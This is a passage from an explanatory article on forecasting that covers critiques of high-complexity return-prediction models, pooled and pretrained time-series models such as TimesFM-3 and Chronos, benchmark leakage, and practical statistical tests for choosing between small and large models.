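| Actual | 2.42 | 3.68 | 0.95 |
| Returns that reverse | −1.84 | −4.10 | −0.63 |
| Scrambled predictors | 2.16 | 3.68 | 0.81 |

The third row is the strongest evidence against the claim that the model learned from its predictors, because the model did almost as well when they contained little information. But scrambling the predictors left their volatility intact, so the model could still have learned something from that. The second row is weaker evidence, since the artificial noise was large and −1.84 is only borderline significant. Still, a model that learns from its data should at least have stopped buying after gains when gains tended to reverse.

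The theory also gives a reason to doubt that the profits came from learning. Nagel notes that with ten features per observation, Kelly and colleagues' own calibration gives a Sharpe ratio about a seventh of what an investor who knew the true relationship could earn. With 1,000 independent and equally important features per observation, the calculation behind my table of Sharpe ratios would give an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.02, far below 0.4.

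 The real features all come from the same 15 predictors and are far from independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

### A missing constant and other objections

Kelly and colleagues left the constant out of their regressions. If the predictors hardly change within a 12-month window, the features are almost constant, and their coefficients can absorb the window's average return. Guo and colleagues tested this by subtracting each feature's average within the window while still leaving out the constant. In regressions without a penalty, this lowered the Sharpe ratio from 0.40 to 0.18.

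They also ran the regressions properly, with a constant. The model with 12,000 features and no penalty then had a Sharpe ratio of 0.45, compared with 0.43 for a strategy based only on the average return of the last 12 months. The t-statistic of the model's extra return was 3.18 when they controlled only for exposure to the market, and 1.46 when they also controlled for that strategy. When they chose the penalty by testing it on past data, they picked the largest one available in almost half of the months. The typical model had about 2.5 effective parameters.

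In another test, Guo and colleagues replaced each window's features with those from a randomly chosen period. Two thirds of these meaningless versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original. They also found that no version of the model earned a significant extra return after 1975.

Guo and colleagues' benchmark is itself a form of momentum, since it follows the last 12 months rather than the long-run average. Their findings therefore agree with Nagel's main point that the strategy profited because recent returns happened to predict the next month's return before 1975. Their theorem that the best penalty is infinite assumes rather than proves that the features have no predictive power.

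Other critics question how much adding features helps. In Nagel's summary, Daniel Buncic found that performance no longer rises with complexity if the investor averages the forecasts from different random draws before measuring performance. Álvaro Cartea and two co-authors showed that errors in measuring the predictors limit the gains from larger models, and Hasan Fallahgoul derived limits that rule out learning complex relationships from such short samples. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) reports that the benefits level off at about 10 features per observation in theory and 50 in the data.

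### The reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025) answer in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have "little bearing" on the theory or the empirical findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity (its number of parameters) from its effective complexity after shrinkage.

According to Nagel, they reply to Buncic that averaging many small models built from different random features amounts to using one large model. The point is fair, because a thousand one-feature models contain a thousand features between them. It also means an investor can get the benefits of a large model by combining small ones.

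They defend leaving out the constant by arguing that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. Guo and colleagues reply that the regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility, and that these scaled returns average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. The constant belongs in the model, though adding it leaves the headline performance much the same.

Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel designed the momentum rule after seeing how their model behaved, so no investor would have had it as a benchmark at the time. This doesn't affect the explanation of what the model computes, though it would matter if Nagel were recommending the rule. The 12-month average doesn't require such hindsight. Kelly and Malamud ran a placebo test, in which their model did worse with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but had constant volatility. Nagel answers that this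 is no surprise, because constant volatility removes the part of the strategy that scales back in volatile times.

A separate line of defence is that returns may be much more predictable than any model's record suggests. Chen and colleagues calculate a lower bound for the R² of a forecaster who knew the true relationship:

true R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L)/(1 + L)

L measures how much noise the fitting method passes on to its forecasts, and depends only on the predictors and the method. In the example with ten features per observation, L is 0.11 and the out-of-sample R² is −0.08, so the bound is about 0.03. The true R² is 0.17, so the out-of-sample R² can be negative even when there is a real signal.

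For the American stock market, Chen and colleagues find a true R² of at least 20 percent, although their models' measured R² is negative. That is hard to believe for monthly returns, because an investor who knew such a relationship could earn a Sharpe ratio more than three times the market's. The bound also assumes that the noise has the same variance every month, but market volatility changes a great deal. Even if the bound is right, it applies to predictions made with complete knowledge, and a forecaster can't use a relationship they have too little data to estimate.

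Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, works out when ridge regression on random features beats a forecast of zero. Below a certain penalty, the regression can't beat zero however strong the signal is. Above it, a weaker signal requires a larger penalty, and the regression needs a stronger signal if the relationship between predictors and returns changes after estimation. If the signal weakens out of sample, extra features make the forecasts deteriorate more. Laguerre used these results to set a minimum penalty for stock market forecasts, and the resulting portfolios did considerably better than a simple short-term reversal strategy.

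The evidence for large models is stronger when the task is to choose among individual shares. Kelly and colleagues report that portfolios built from thousands of nonlinear combinations of 130 company characteristics had higher out-of-sample Sharpe ratios than well-known models with a few factors. Their data cover American shares from 1963 to 2021, so each month provides returns on many companies instead of one return on the market. Nagel notes that these models did better with 360 months of data than with 12, as they should if they are learning real patterns. The market-timing model did better with 12 months than with longer samples.

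## Do models trained on many series beat models fitted to one?

The return models that learned from thousands of companies had far more data than a single market index can provide. Many businesses also have many related series. A retailer, for example, records sales for every product in every shop. A local model is fitted to one series, while a global model fits a single set of parameters to many series together. Global models won the M4 and M5 forecasting competitions. Since about 2023, developers have extended the idea to pretrained forecasting models, which learn from a huge collection of series and then forecast series that were not in it.

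### What pooling does to estimation error

Suppose a chain has 1,000 shops with 36 months of sales each. Sales in every shop depend on twenty independent predictors, plus unavoidable noise with a variance of 1. A separate regression for each shop has an expected squared error of 1 + 20/15, or 2.33. If all the shops respond to the predictors in the same way, the chain can fit one regression to all 36,000 observations, which reduces the expected squared error to less than 1.001.

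Shops rarely respond identically, though. Suppose each coefficient varies across shops with a standard deviation of 0.1. The pooled regression gives every shop the average coefficient, which adds 20 × 0.1², or 0.2, to the squared error. This added error is bias, so more data doesn't reduce it.

| Method | 36 months per shop | 600 months per shop |
|---|---|---|
| One regression per shop | 2.33 | 1.03 |
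| Pooled, identical shops | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pooled, shops that differ | 1.20 | 1.20 |

In this example, a shop's own regression becomes the better choice after 121 months. With only 36 months, pooling would be better even if the coefficients varied with a standard deviation of 0.25.

The 36,000 observations also contain less information than 36,000 independent ones would, because the same weather and the same recessions affect many shops at once. If any two shops' predictors have a correlation of 0.3, and their noise does too, 1,000 shops provide about as much information as 11 unrelated ones. Estimation would then add about 5 percent to the squared error, still far less than the 133 percent it adds with separate regressions.

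### One model for series that differ

Pablo Montero-Manso and Rob Hyndman argued in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2021) that pooling need not be risky, even when the series have little in common. They proved, without assuming that the series are similar, that a global model can produce the same forecasts as a set of local models.

Suppose one shop's sales rise by 2 units a month and another's by 5. Local trend models would need a separate slope for each shop, but a global model can forecast both exactly by adding the latest change to the latest value. It needs no separate parameters because each shop's history already shows how fast its sales are rising. With noisy data, the rule would have to use more past values, so a global model usually needs a longer memory than a local one.

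Montero-Manso and Hyndman also compared total numbers of parameters. In their tests, global linear models were competitive with local methods while using far fewer parameters in total. Exponential smoothing has two parameters per series, so a firm with 1,000 series estimates 2,000. A global regression on the last twelve values has 13, however many series there are. A global model can therefore have more parameters than any one local model but fewer than all the local models combined.

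Smyl's hybrid, which won M4, gave each series its own smoothing parameters and starting seasonal factors, and used them to remove the series' level and seasonal pattern. A neural network with weights shared across series then forecast the adjusted values. The method therefore had to estimate only a handful of parameters from any single short history.

Im's winning entry in M5 pooled Walmart's data by store, by store and category, and by store and department. Each store-level model learned from 3,049 products. One product may have had only a single price cut in five years, which is too few to estimate how price cuts affect its sales, but thousands of products together provide plenty of examples. M5's exponential smoothing benchmark is larger than it looks next to Im's 220 tree models, because it fitted at least two numbers to each of 30,490 series, or about 61,000 in all.

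### Pretrained forecasting models

Large neural networks did not always benefit from more parameters. In 2023 Ailing Zeng and three co-authors showed that simple linear models could beat transformers, the networks behind modern language models, on the standard long-range forecasting datasets. Each of those transformers was trained on a single dataset, whereas pretrained models learn from a much larger and more varied collection.

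Google Research released one such model, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. It has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion data points, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026). That is about 3,000 points per parameter, compared with about five for a local model with five parameters and 24 months of data.

To forecast a new series with TimesFM-3, the user supplies its history without re-estimating the model's parameters. The model divides the history into blocks of 32 points, combines the information in them, and returns nine quantiles for each future date, with the median as the point forecast. Chen and Wang consider this approach most useful for short series, which have too little data to estimate a model of their own.

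Fixed parameters don't remove all the variance, because the level, trend and seasonal pattern still come from the 24 months supplied, and a different 24 months would have given a different forecast. But the rule for turning a history into a forecast comes from the training data, so it reflects how much weight such evidence usually deserves. The effect is much like shrinkage towards a sensible default.

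The figure of 3,000 points per parameter exaggerates how much the model had to learn from. The trillion points include Wikipedia page views and the popularity of Google searches, many of which rise and fall with the same news. Some training series are synthetic and contain only the patterns their designers put in. The model can also produce a biased forecast for a series unlike any in the collection, however much data it was trained on.

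### TimesFM-3 on nine known processes

Ebrahim and colleagues wanted a test on data that TimesFM-3 could not have seen, so they generated their own. They used nine processes:

- three ARIMA processes without seasonality
- a seasonal ARIMA process
- an exponential smoothing process with a trend and a season
- a series whose level jumps
- growth that levels off
- intermittent demand, with many zeros
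- an autoregression with changing volatility

For each process, they simulated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for a total of 7,200 series in 36 scenarios. Each method forecast the next 12 values. The classical methods were seasonal naive, Theta, automatic versions of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and an equally weighted average of the last three. The classical methods received the correct seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the numbers.

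TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 of the 36 scenarios. A classical method did best in the other 20, and in ten of those it was ARIMA. The methods differed more in how badly they could fail. The table shows each method's error divided by that of the best method in the same scenario.

| Method | Median scenario | Worst scenario | Worst, without two-cycle cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
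| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

The last column leaves out the two scenarios in which a seasonal series had only 24 observations, or two yearly cycles, which is where ARIMA and exponential smoothing failed worst. Even on data from a smoothing process, for which it is the correct family of models, exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03. Seasonal naive, which estimates no parameters, had a MASE of 1.14, and TimesFM-3 had 1.15.

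The cause was the lack of a seasonal pattern in the forecasts, not overfitting. The automatic procedure never selected a seasonal model for these series. A seasonal smoothing model needs a starting value for each month, and the selection criterion heavily penalizes that many parameters when there are only 24 observations. Seasonal naive avoids the problem by copying last year's values.

This comparison depends partly on giving seasonal naive the right period. In another version of the experiment, the classical methods had to test for seasonality first, which they couldn't do with two cycles. ARIMA's worst ratio then fell to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55. ARIMA's forecasts in its worst scenario were no better than before, but the ratio fell because seasonal naive was less accurate without being given the period.

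With at least four cycles of data, ARIMA's error was 21 to 24 percent lower than TimesFM-3's on seasonal ARIMA data. On data from the seasonal smoothing process, its error was 4 to 12 percent lower. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input made its forecasts worse in seven of eight seasonal scenarios.

Ebrahim and colleagues also measured how much accuracy ARIMA loses by selecting its structure from the data. They compared the ordinary automatic version with one that was given the correct number of past values and past errors, leaving only the coefficients to estimate. At 24 observations, the automatic version had errors 10 to 14 percent higher on the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes. The version given the correct structure beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 ARIMA scenarios, so much of the pretrained model's advantage on short series came from avoiding selection error.

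More data can also make a small model worse if its form is wrong. Theta assumes a fixed seasonal pattern, but the pattern in the seasonal ARIMA process drifts. As Theta averaged in more outdated seasons, its MASE on that process rose from 1.94 with 48 observations to 4.16 with 200.

### How far do the simulation results extend?

TimesFM-3's low worst-case ratio is not typical of pretrained models. Four others, including the previous version, TimesFM-2.5, had worst-case ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, at best slightly better than ARIMA's.

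The ratio also applies only to short horizons. In a second experiment with forecasts up to 48 steps ahead, ARIMA had a smaller worst-case error than TimesFM-3 from step 25 onwards. On series that had levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3 predicted a fall to 128 by the last step. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for seasonal naive.

For intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 had a MASE 22 to 27 percent below that of the best general classical method. But a forecast of zero every month did even better, although a shop that ordered stock on such forecasts would constantly run out. About 70 percent of the values were zero, and absolute error is lowest for forecasts near the median, so this result is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

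The main comparison was fixed in writing before any forecasts were made, but the worst-case ratio was defined afterwards. When the parameters of the nine processes were varied and outliers added, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the best classical method's stayed above 2. The pattern is fairly robust as long as the classical methods know the seasonal period, but it is a poor guide to individual real series. For 1,000 monthly series from M4, results on the most similar simulated series barely helped predict whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would do better.

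On those 1,000 series, TimesFM-3 did about as well as the entries that placed fifth to seventh in M4 in 2018. The top four entries beat all five pretrained models. A simple average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA had an overall score of 0.868, almost as good as TimesFM-3's 0.862. Lower scores are better, and a seasonally adjusted naive forecast scores 1.

These series were unusually long, with a median of 281 months, so Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the test using only the most recent months of each series. The table shows the average MASE.

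| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Average of three methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |

As the arithmetic of pooling predicts, the pretrained model leads when each series is too short to estimate much from, and local models catch up as their data accumulate. An average of three local models catches up by 48 months.

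### What do the public benchmarks show?

Pretrained models do much better on public benchmarks. GIFT-Eval, the most widely used, has 97 forecasting tasks and scores predicted quantiles relative to a seasonal naive forecast. The table combines a July 2026 snapshot from Chen and Wang's review with September figures from *t0* (2026) by Meyer, Sole and colleagues, who make a competing pretrained model.

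| Model | Parameters | Error relative to seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | a few per series | 0.912 |
| DLinear | fitted to each dataset | 0.846 |
| Toto 2.0, smallest | 22 million | 0.496 |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.485 |
| Toto 2.0, largest | 2.45 billion | 0.476 |
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.456 |

Pretraining has overturned the 2023 result in which linear models, including DLinear, beat transformers. But the number of parameters matters much less among pretrained models. The largest version of Toto has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and its error is only 4 percent lower.

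*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest comparison with classical methods. Its statistical benchmark combines four small models in the same way as one of the best M4 entries. Across 100 tasks, Chronos-2 had a MASE about 23 percent lower than this combination. Some of this lead came from extra information, since Chronos-2 can use variables such as prices and promotions. TiRex, a pretrained model with 35 million parameters that uses only past values, still had an error about 16 percent lower than the combination's. Several of the paper's authors also developed Chronos-2, and the combination failed to run on four tasks, where it received the seasonal naive score. Neither point seems enough to explain such a large gap.

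The type of data probably explains more of the contrast with the M4 results. Only 15 of the 96 datasets in *fev-bench* are monthly, quarterly or yearly. Hourly data often have both a daily and a weekly cycle, but standard ARIMA and smoothing models allow for only one. Hourly series are also long enough to give a pretrained model many repetitions of each cycle.

Classical methods rank low in some benchmarks. In *TempusBench*, Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on datasets that they describe as absent from known training collections. TiRex, a pretrained model, came first on single-series tasks, and ARIMA came 36th. But Theta came 52nd, behind seasonal naive. Theta did so much better in the M competitions that a poor implementation seems likely here. Pretraining did not guarantee a high rank either, since the model in last place was also pretrained.

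Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, considers poorly implemented statistical benchmarks a serious weakness of this research, citing a critique by Christoph Bergmeir. In August 2026, Hyndman thought that pretrained models had changed how organisations produce forecasts, because one model can serve many series without separate fitting, but that researchers had not yet shown a general improvement in accuracy.

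### Leakage

A benchmark is out of sample only if its answers were not in the training data. That is hard to guarantee for a model trained on a trillion points, since most benchmarks reuse public datasets. Hyndman cites a 2025 study by Marcel Meyer and three co-authors, who examined 401 datasets used across 22 pretrained models. Only 6 percent had never appeared in any model's training data.

The 94 percent figure counts every dataset that at least one of the 22 models has used, so an individual model may have seen less of its test data. For *fev-bench*, developers report that their training data overlaps with none of the tasks for Chronos-2, 10 percent for TimesFM-2.5 and 28 percent for Moirai 2.0. Shchur and colleagues replace the affected scores with those of an older model that had not seen the data. When they dropped ten affected tasks and left out Moirai 2.0, the ranking of the other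 models did not change. The procedure relies on developers to report overlap accurately.

Leakage can also be indirect. Hyndman points out that series outside the training data may have gone through the same shocks as series inside it. Training a model on one city's electricity demand during the pandemic gives it information about demand in another city, even if that city's figures are not in the training data. Forecasters in early 2020 did not have this information.

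New datasets reduce the risk of direct leakage. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, and tested 12 pretrained models on them. Newer versions of a model consistently beat older ones, which is good evidence that the progress is not just memorisation. But the only baseline in their main comparison is seasonal naive, so it can't show whether the pretrained models would have beaten ARIMA.

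Data recorded after training give the cleanest test. The documented real-world training data for TimesFM-3 end in 2023. Ebrahim and colleagues took 101 monthly American economic series, supplied 240 months of history up to December 2024, and forecast the next 18 months. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, followed by TiRex and the average of three classical methods at 0.556. TimesFM-3 had 0.607. Apart from seasonal naive, which did worse, the methods were not statistically distinguishable.

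The test gives some reason to doubt that the large leads on public benchmarks carry over to long monthly economic series. It doesn't show that ARIMA is better, because most of these series respond to the same economy and all the forecasts started from the same month.

### How much data does a local model need to catch up?

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) looked for the amount of data at which classical methods overtake pretrained ones. They trained seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and gradient-boosted trees on the latest 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the training data in each of 30 datasets. They compared these with pretrained versions of Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama, whose parameters stayed fixed.

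| Result | Datasets | Observations needed to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models always ahead | 16 | – |
| Classical methods overtake with at most 5% of the data | 6 | 21 to 6,324 |
| Classical methods overtake with 20% or more | 8 | 24 to 22,177 |

On two datasets in the last group, the pretrained models regained the lead once the classical methods had all the data, which brought their wins with full training data to 18 of the 30 datasets. The gap was sometimes large. On hourly pedestrian counts, the best pretrained model had a MASE of 0.381 and the best classical method 1.291. On an average of monthly series from M3, ARIMA did better, with 0.602 against 2.061 for the best pretrained model.

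The datasets where classical methods overtook pretrained models early were mostly smooth, with small changes from one observation to the next. Simple extrapolation works well on such series and needs little data. Jerome and Simon tried to predict the outcome from each dataset's length, seasonality, noise and persistence, but were right only 40 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing that the pretrained models would stay ahead.

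The clearest pattern was in ten seasonal datasets with fewer than 700 training observations. With less than 20 percent of the data, classical methods did not beat the pretrained models on any of the ten. But six of them had too few observations to fit the classical methods at all, so the pretrained models won by default. With more data, classical methods overtook the pretrained models on five of the ten.

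Several choices in the study affect these break-even points. Jerome and Simon averaged up to 200 series from each large collection into one, which removes much of the noise and makes local parameters easier to estimate. But they also put the classical methods at a disadvantage by fitting ARIMA and exponential smoothing to at most 200 observations and allowing no seasonal cycle longer than 24 periods. This excludes the 96-period daily cycle in 15-minute data. The pretrained models could also use recent history that the classical methods had not used for estimation. A better-specified small model might therefore have won on some of the 16 datasets where pretrained models stayed ahead.

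Jerome and Simon also tested fine-tuning, which re-estimates part of a pretrained model on the new series. Fine-tuning on a short series brings back the estimation error that pretraining had avoided. Using a common method that adjusts a small set of added parameters, they improved the best score by more than 5 percent on only three datasets and worsened it by more than 5 percent on 11. The error rose most, by 52 percent, on a weekly series with 227 training observations.

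### Trends and pretrained models

Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, suggests that the strength of a series' trend may help predict which model wins. Cherif tested a small version of Chronos-Bolt on 36 series, forecasting each from eight dates, and divided the series by how much of their movement came from a trend. Chronos-Bolt won on 78 percent of the series with weaker trends but 44 percent of those with stronger trends.

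| Method | MASE, weaker trends | MASE, stronger trends |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Theta | 1.18 | 1.49 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend | 1.67 | 1.64 |

To find the reason, Cherif generated series with known trends and compared the slope of each forecast with the true slope. Chronos forecasts rose at 80 percent of the true rate on straight trends and 36 percent on exponential trends. Exponential smoothing came within 2 percent of the true rate on both. Chronos shrinks trends towards a flat line, much as Theta does by halving the slope. This makes forecasts less accurate when a trend continues but reduces overshooting when it doesn't.

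The comparison with exponential smoothing overstates the effect. Cherif's version always included a straight-line trend, even for series that had none, while standard software can leave the trend out or let it flatten. Chronos led Theta by 17 percent on series with weaker trends and 7 percent on those with stronger ones, a much smaller contrast. Several of the series are famous textbook examples, such as monthly airline passengers, and Cherif does not discuss whether Chronos was trained on them.

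Other pretrained models may treat trends differently. In the test on American data for 2025 and 2026, TimesFM-3 extended recent movements much too far in a few series, which raised its average error. For example, it did this with the fall in short-term interest rates after the 2024 cuts.

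## How should a forecaster choose between a small and a large model?

A forecaster can settle much of this choice before running any test by setting a good benchmark and comparing the amount of data with the number of parameters. Testing the models on past data helps with the rest, but is usually less decisive than people expect. One example is a company with 96 months of sales figures and 15 candidate predictors.

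### Set a strong benchmark

The company should start with a seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing, and an equally weighted average of two or three small methods, such as exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta. The average takes a few lines of code, and similar averages of local methods came close to the best pretrained model on M4's monthly data. Hyndman advises giving the statistical benchmark the same care as the new model, including tuning and averaging.

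Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, suggests half-seriously that a new method has a 7.5 percent chance of beating exponential smoothing, because that was the share of M5 teams that did. The chance is probably higher for a team that keeps working on its model. But even the winner had a lower squared error than exponential smoothing on only 58.5 percent of the series.

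### Compare the data with the parameters

Next, the company can work out how much its predictors have to explain. By the formula for estimation error, fitting 15 independent predictors to 96 months by least squares multiplies the noise variance by 1 + 15/80, or 1.19. The regression therefore beats a forecast of the average only if the noise is less than 1/1.19, or 84 percent, of the variance of sales. The predictors have to explain the other 16 percent. In general, k predictors and T observations require a share of at least

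k/(T − 1)

| Months of data | 3 predictors | 15 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.6% | 43% |
| 96 | 3.2% | 16% |
| 240 | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The share in the table is what the predictors would explain if the company knew their true coefficients. The R² on past data is much higher because the regression also fits noise. With 96 months of data, 15 columns of random numbers would have an R² of about 16 percent on average, and 15 predictors that truly explain 16 percent would have one of about 29 percent. Adjusted R², which most statistical software reports, corrects for this on average, but it is still a rough guide. Its standard error with 15 useless predictors is about 6 percentage points.

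The count should include every predictor the company tried. If it tries 15 predictors and keeps the best three, the 3.2 percent hurdle in the table is too low. The hurdle is also higher when the predictors and the noise both persist from month to month.

### Try shrinkage or pooling before dropping predictors

Suppose the 15 predictors are about equally useful and together explain 10 percent of the variance, too little for least squares. If the variance of sales is 1, the expected squared errors are:

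| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Average of past sales | 1.00 |
| Least squares, 15 predictors | 1.07 |
| Ridge regression, best penalty | 0.96 |

As with the twenty weak predictors, shrinkage does better than either least squares or dropping the predictors, but estimating the penalty reduces the gain.

If the company has records from many similar shops, it can estimate the coefficients from all of them together. If it knows only whether each predictor should raise or lower sales, it can give the predictors equal weights. A pretrained model is worth trying when the sales history is short and seasonal.

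### Test from successive dates

The company can now compare the remaining candidates with a rolling-origin test. It might fit them to the first 48 months, forecast months 49 to 84 one at a time, and set the last 12 months aside. Testing on its own sales is also the best protection against benchmark leakage, since those sales are unlikely to be in a pretrained model's training data. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) likewise tests pretrained models on private records of electricity use.

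Starting the test earlier gives more forecasts to average but leaves less data for the first estimates. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) reports that researchers have little guidance on when to start it. In the studies it cites, the test period ranges from one-twentieth to ten times the length of the initial estimation period.

Starting the test early also puts large models at a disadvantage. If the 15 predictors explain 20 percent of the variance, least squares has an expected squared error of 1.18 with 48 months of data and 0.95 with 96. It beats the past average only after 76 months, so it would probably lose a test on months 49 to 84 even though it is the better choice for month 97. The company should therefore check whether the large model's relative error falls as it gets more data.

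### How many forecasts does it take to detect a gain?

Suppose the large model has a squared error 5 percent lower than the small one's. The usual way to judge whether such a gap could be luck is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995:

1. At each date, subtract the large model's squared error from the small model's.
2. Average these differences.
3. Divide the average by its standard error.

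In a one-sided test of whether the large model is better, a result above 1.645 is significant at the 5 percent level. For forecasts several months ahead, one surprise affects several successive errors, so the standard error has to allow for the resulting correlation.

The number of dates needed depends on how similar the two models' errors are, because surprises that affect both models equally cancel in the first step. If the errors are normal with a correlation of 0.9, and each is unrelated to the ones before it, a true gain of 5 percent reaches 1.645 on average after about 790 dates, or more than 65 years of monthly forecasts. Even then, the company has only about an even chance of a significant result. An 80 percent chance takes about 1,800 dates. An even chance takes fewer than 100 dates if the correlation is 0.99 and about 3,100 if it is 0.5.

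Larger gains are easier to detect but still need a long test. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of models to find how large a gain must be to be statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.5, a gain of 20 percent is only just significant with 160 dates. In a real example, an ARIMA model forecast American share prices over 96 quarters with a squared error 16 percent below that of a no-change forecast, but the gain narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level.

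The result of a short test can also depend on a single observation. One model of the American wheat market beat another by 19 percent over 16 quarters, and the gap was statistically significant. When Ashley removed one unusual quarter, the gap was still 15 percent but no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Plotting the errors would reveal this kind of problem immediately.

A company with many series has more evidence, but the evidence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of series, because the same events affect many of them. The company can account for this by averaging the differences across all series at each date and treating each average as one observation.

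Two models may differ in accuracy even if a test finds no significant difference, and the company still has to choose one. Requiring a significant difference before switching to the large model makes sense if it costs more to run. If the costs are similar, the company can use the model with the lower error or average the two models' forecasts.

### When the large model contains the small one

Forecasters often compare nested models, where the large model is the small one plus extra predictors. If the extra predictors are useless, the large model should have a higher squared error on the test data, because it estimates coefficients whose true value is zero. An ordinary test can therefore miss predictors that contain some information.

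Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove this handicap. Write e₁ for the small model's error and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ for the small and large models' forecasts. The difference between the squared errors is then

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁) − (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)²

If the extra predictors are useless, the first term on the right averages about zero. The second term is never positive and measures the noise that the extra coefficients add. Clark and West add (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)² back at each date, then divide the average by its standard error as before. In 48 sets of simulations with useless predictors, they ran tests designed to give a false alarm 10 percent of the time. The median false alarm rate was under 1 percent without the adjustment and about 8 percent with it.

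The adjusted test shows whether the extra predictors contain information, not whether the large model forecasts better. When the 15 predictors explain 10 percent of the variance, least squares with 96 months of data does worse than the past average by 0.07, but the adjustment turns this into an expected gain of 0.20. A company that gets a significant adjusted result and a higher raw error for the large model should try shrinkage, since the predictors are useful but least squares estimates their coefficients too poorly.

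To choose a model for actual use, the company should compare the raw errors. Clark and McCracken describe a result by Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White that allows the ordinary test for this comparison, even when the models are nested. The result requires both models to be re-estimated on a fixed-length window that is short compared with the test period.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015) argue in *Comment* that compensating large models for their size weakens a protection against searching through many models for one that wins by luck. Without the adjustment, a useless large model rarely wins out of sample. In their simulations, which used 50 observations and four useless predictors per regression, a single regression has a 5 percent chance of passing a given threshold on the data used to fit it. To have the same chance out of sample, a researcher would have to try all 4,845 combinations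 of four predictors from a pool of 20.

### Why the best of many models disappoints

Suppose the company tests 20 equally accurate models, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.9. Over 36 forecast dates, the model that scores best will appear to have a squared error about 19 percent below its true value, by luck. This apparent gain is larger than most of the real gains in forecasting competitions. The same problem probably affected the M5 teams whose counted submission did worse than another of their own.

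To guard against this, the company picks one model using months 49 to 84, then scores it and the benchmark on the final 12 months, 85 to 96. Those months played no part in the choice, so the search does not bias the score. If the company dislikes the result and tries another model, those months have then influenced the choice.

Twelve months are too few to confirm a small gain. The standard error of the difference is about 25 percent of the squared error, so the final period can show only whether the model fails badly. After this check, the company should re-estimate the chosen model on all 96 months.

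Tests by Halbert White and Peter Hansen estimate whether the best of many models beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain, but Clark and McCracken point out that these tests don't suit nested models. Hansen and Timmermann found that trying several starting dates for a test and reporting the most favourable one can more than quadruple a 5 percent rate of false alarms. It is safer to choose the starting date and a short list of candidate models in advance.

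### Weigh the cost against the gain

Even small models can require a lot of computation when software searches many versions of them for every series. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, measured this on 50,045 monthly series from the M competitions. They varied how many forms of exponential smoothing the software could choose from and how many past values and past errors an ARIMA model could use.

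| Search | MASE | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, 19 forms | 1.046 | 1.27 |
| Exponential smoothing, 15 forms | 0.947 | 0.80 |
| Exponential smoothing, 8 forms | 0.942 | 0.37 |
| ARIMA, up to 1 term | 0.962 | 0.03 |
| ARIMA, up to 2 terms | 0.938 | 0.14 |
| ARIMA, up to 4 terms | 0.931 | 4.28 |
| ARIMA, up to 8 terms | 0.941 | 255 |

The 19-form search did badly because it included trends that grow by a constant percentage, which sometimes produced absurd forecasts. Standard software already leaves these trends out, so it is fairer to compare the 15-form search with the 8-form search. The 8-form search took less than half the time and was very slightly more accurate. For ARIMA, one term was too few, but allowing more than four only increased computation and error. Gradient-boosted trees trained on all the series had a MASE of 0.921, about 2 percent better than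 the 8-form search, but took about 20 times as long.

Petropoulos and colleagues then forecast a year of daily sales for 28,298 of the Walmart series from M5, starting from 13 successive dates. They compared two smoothing searches with a simplified version of the winning M5 method.

| Method | Scaled error | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.717 | 0.71 |
| Exponential smoothing, 6 forms | 0.713 | 0.60 |
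| Exponential smoothing, 4 forms | 0.714 | 0.42 |

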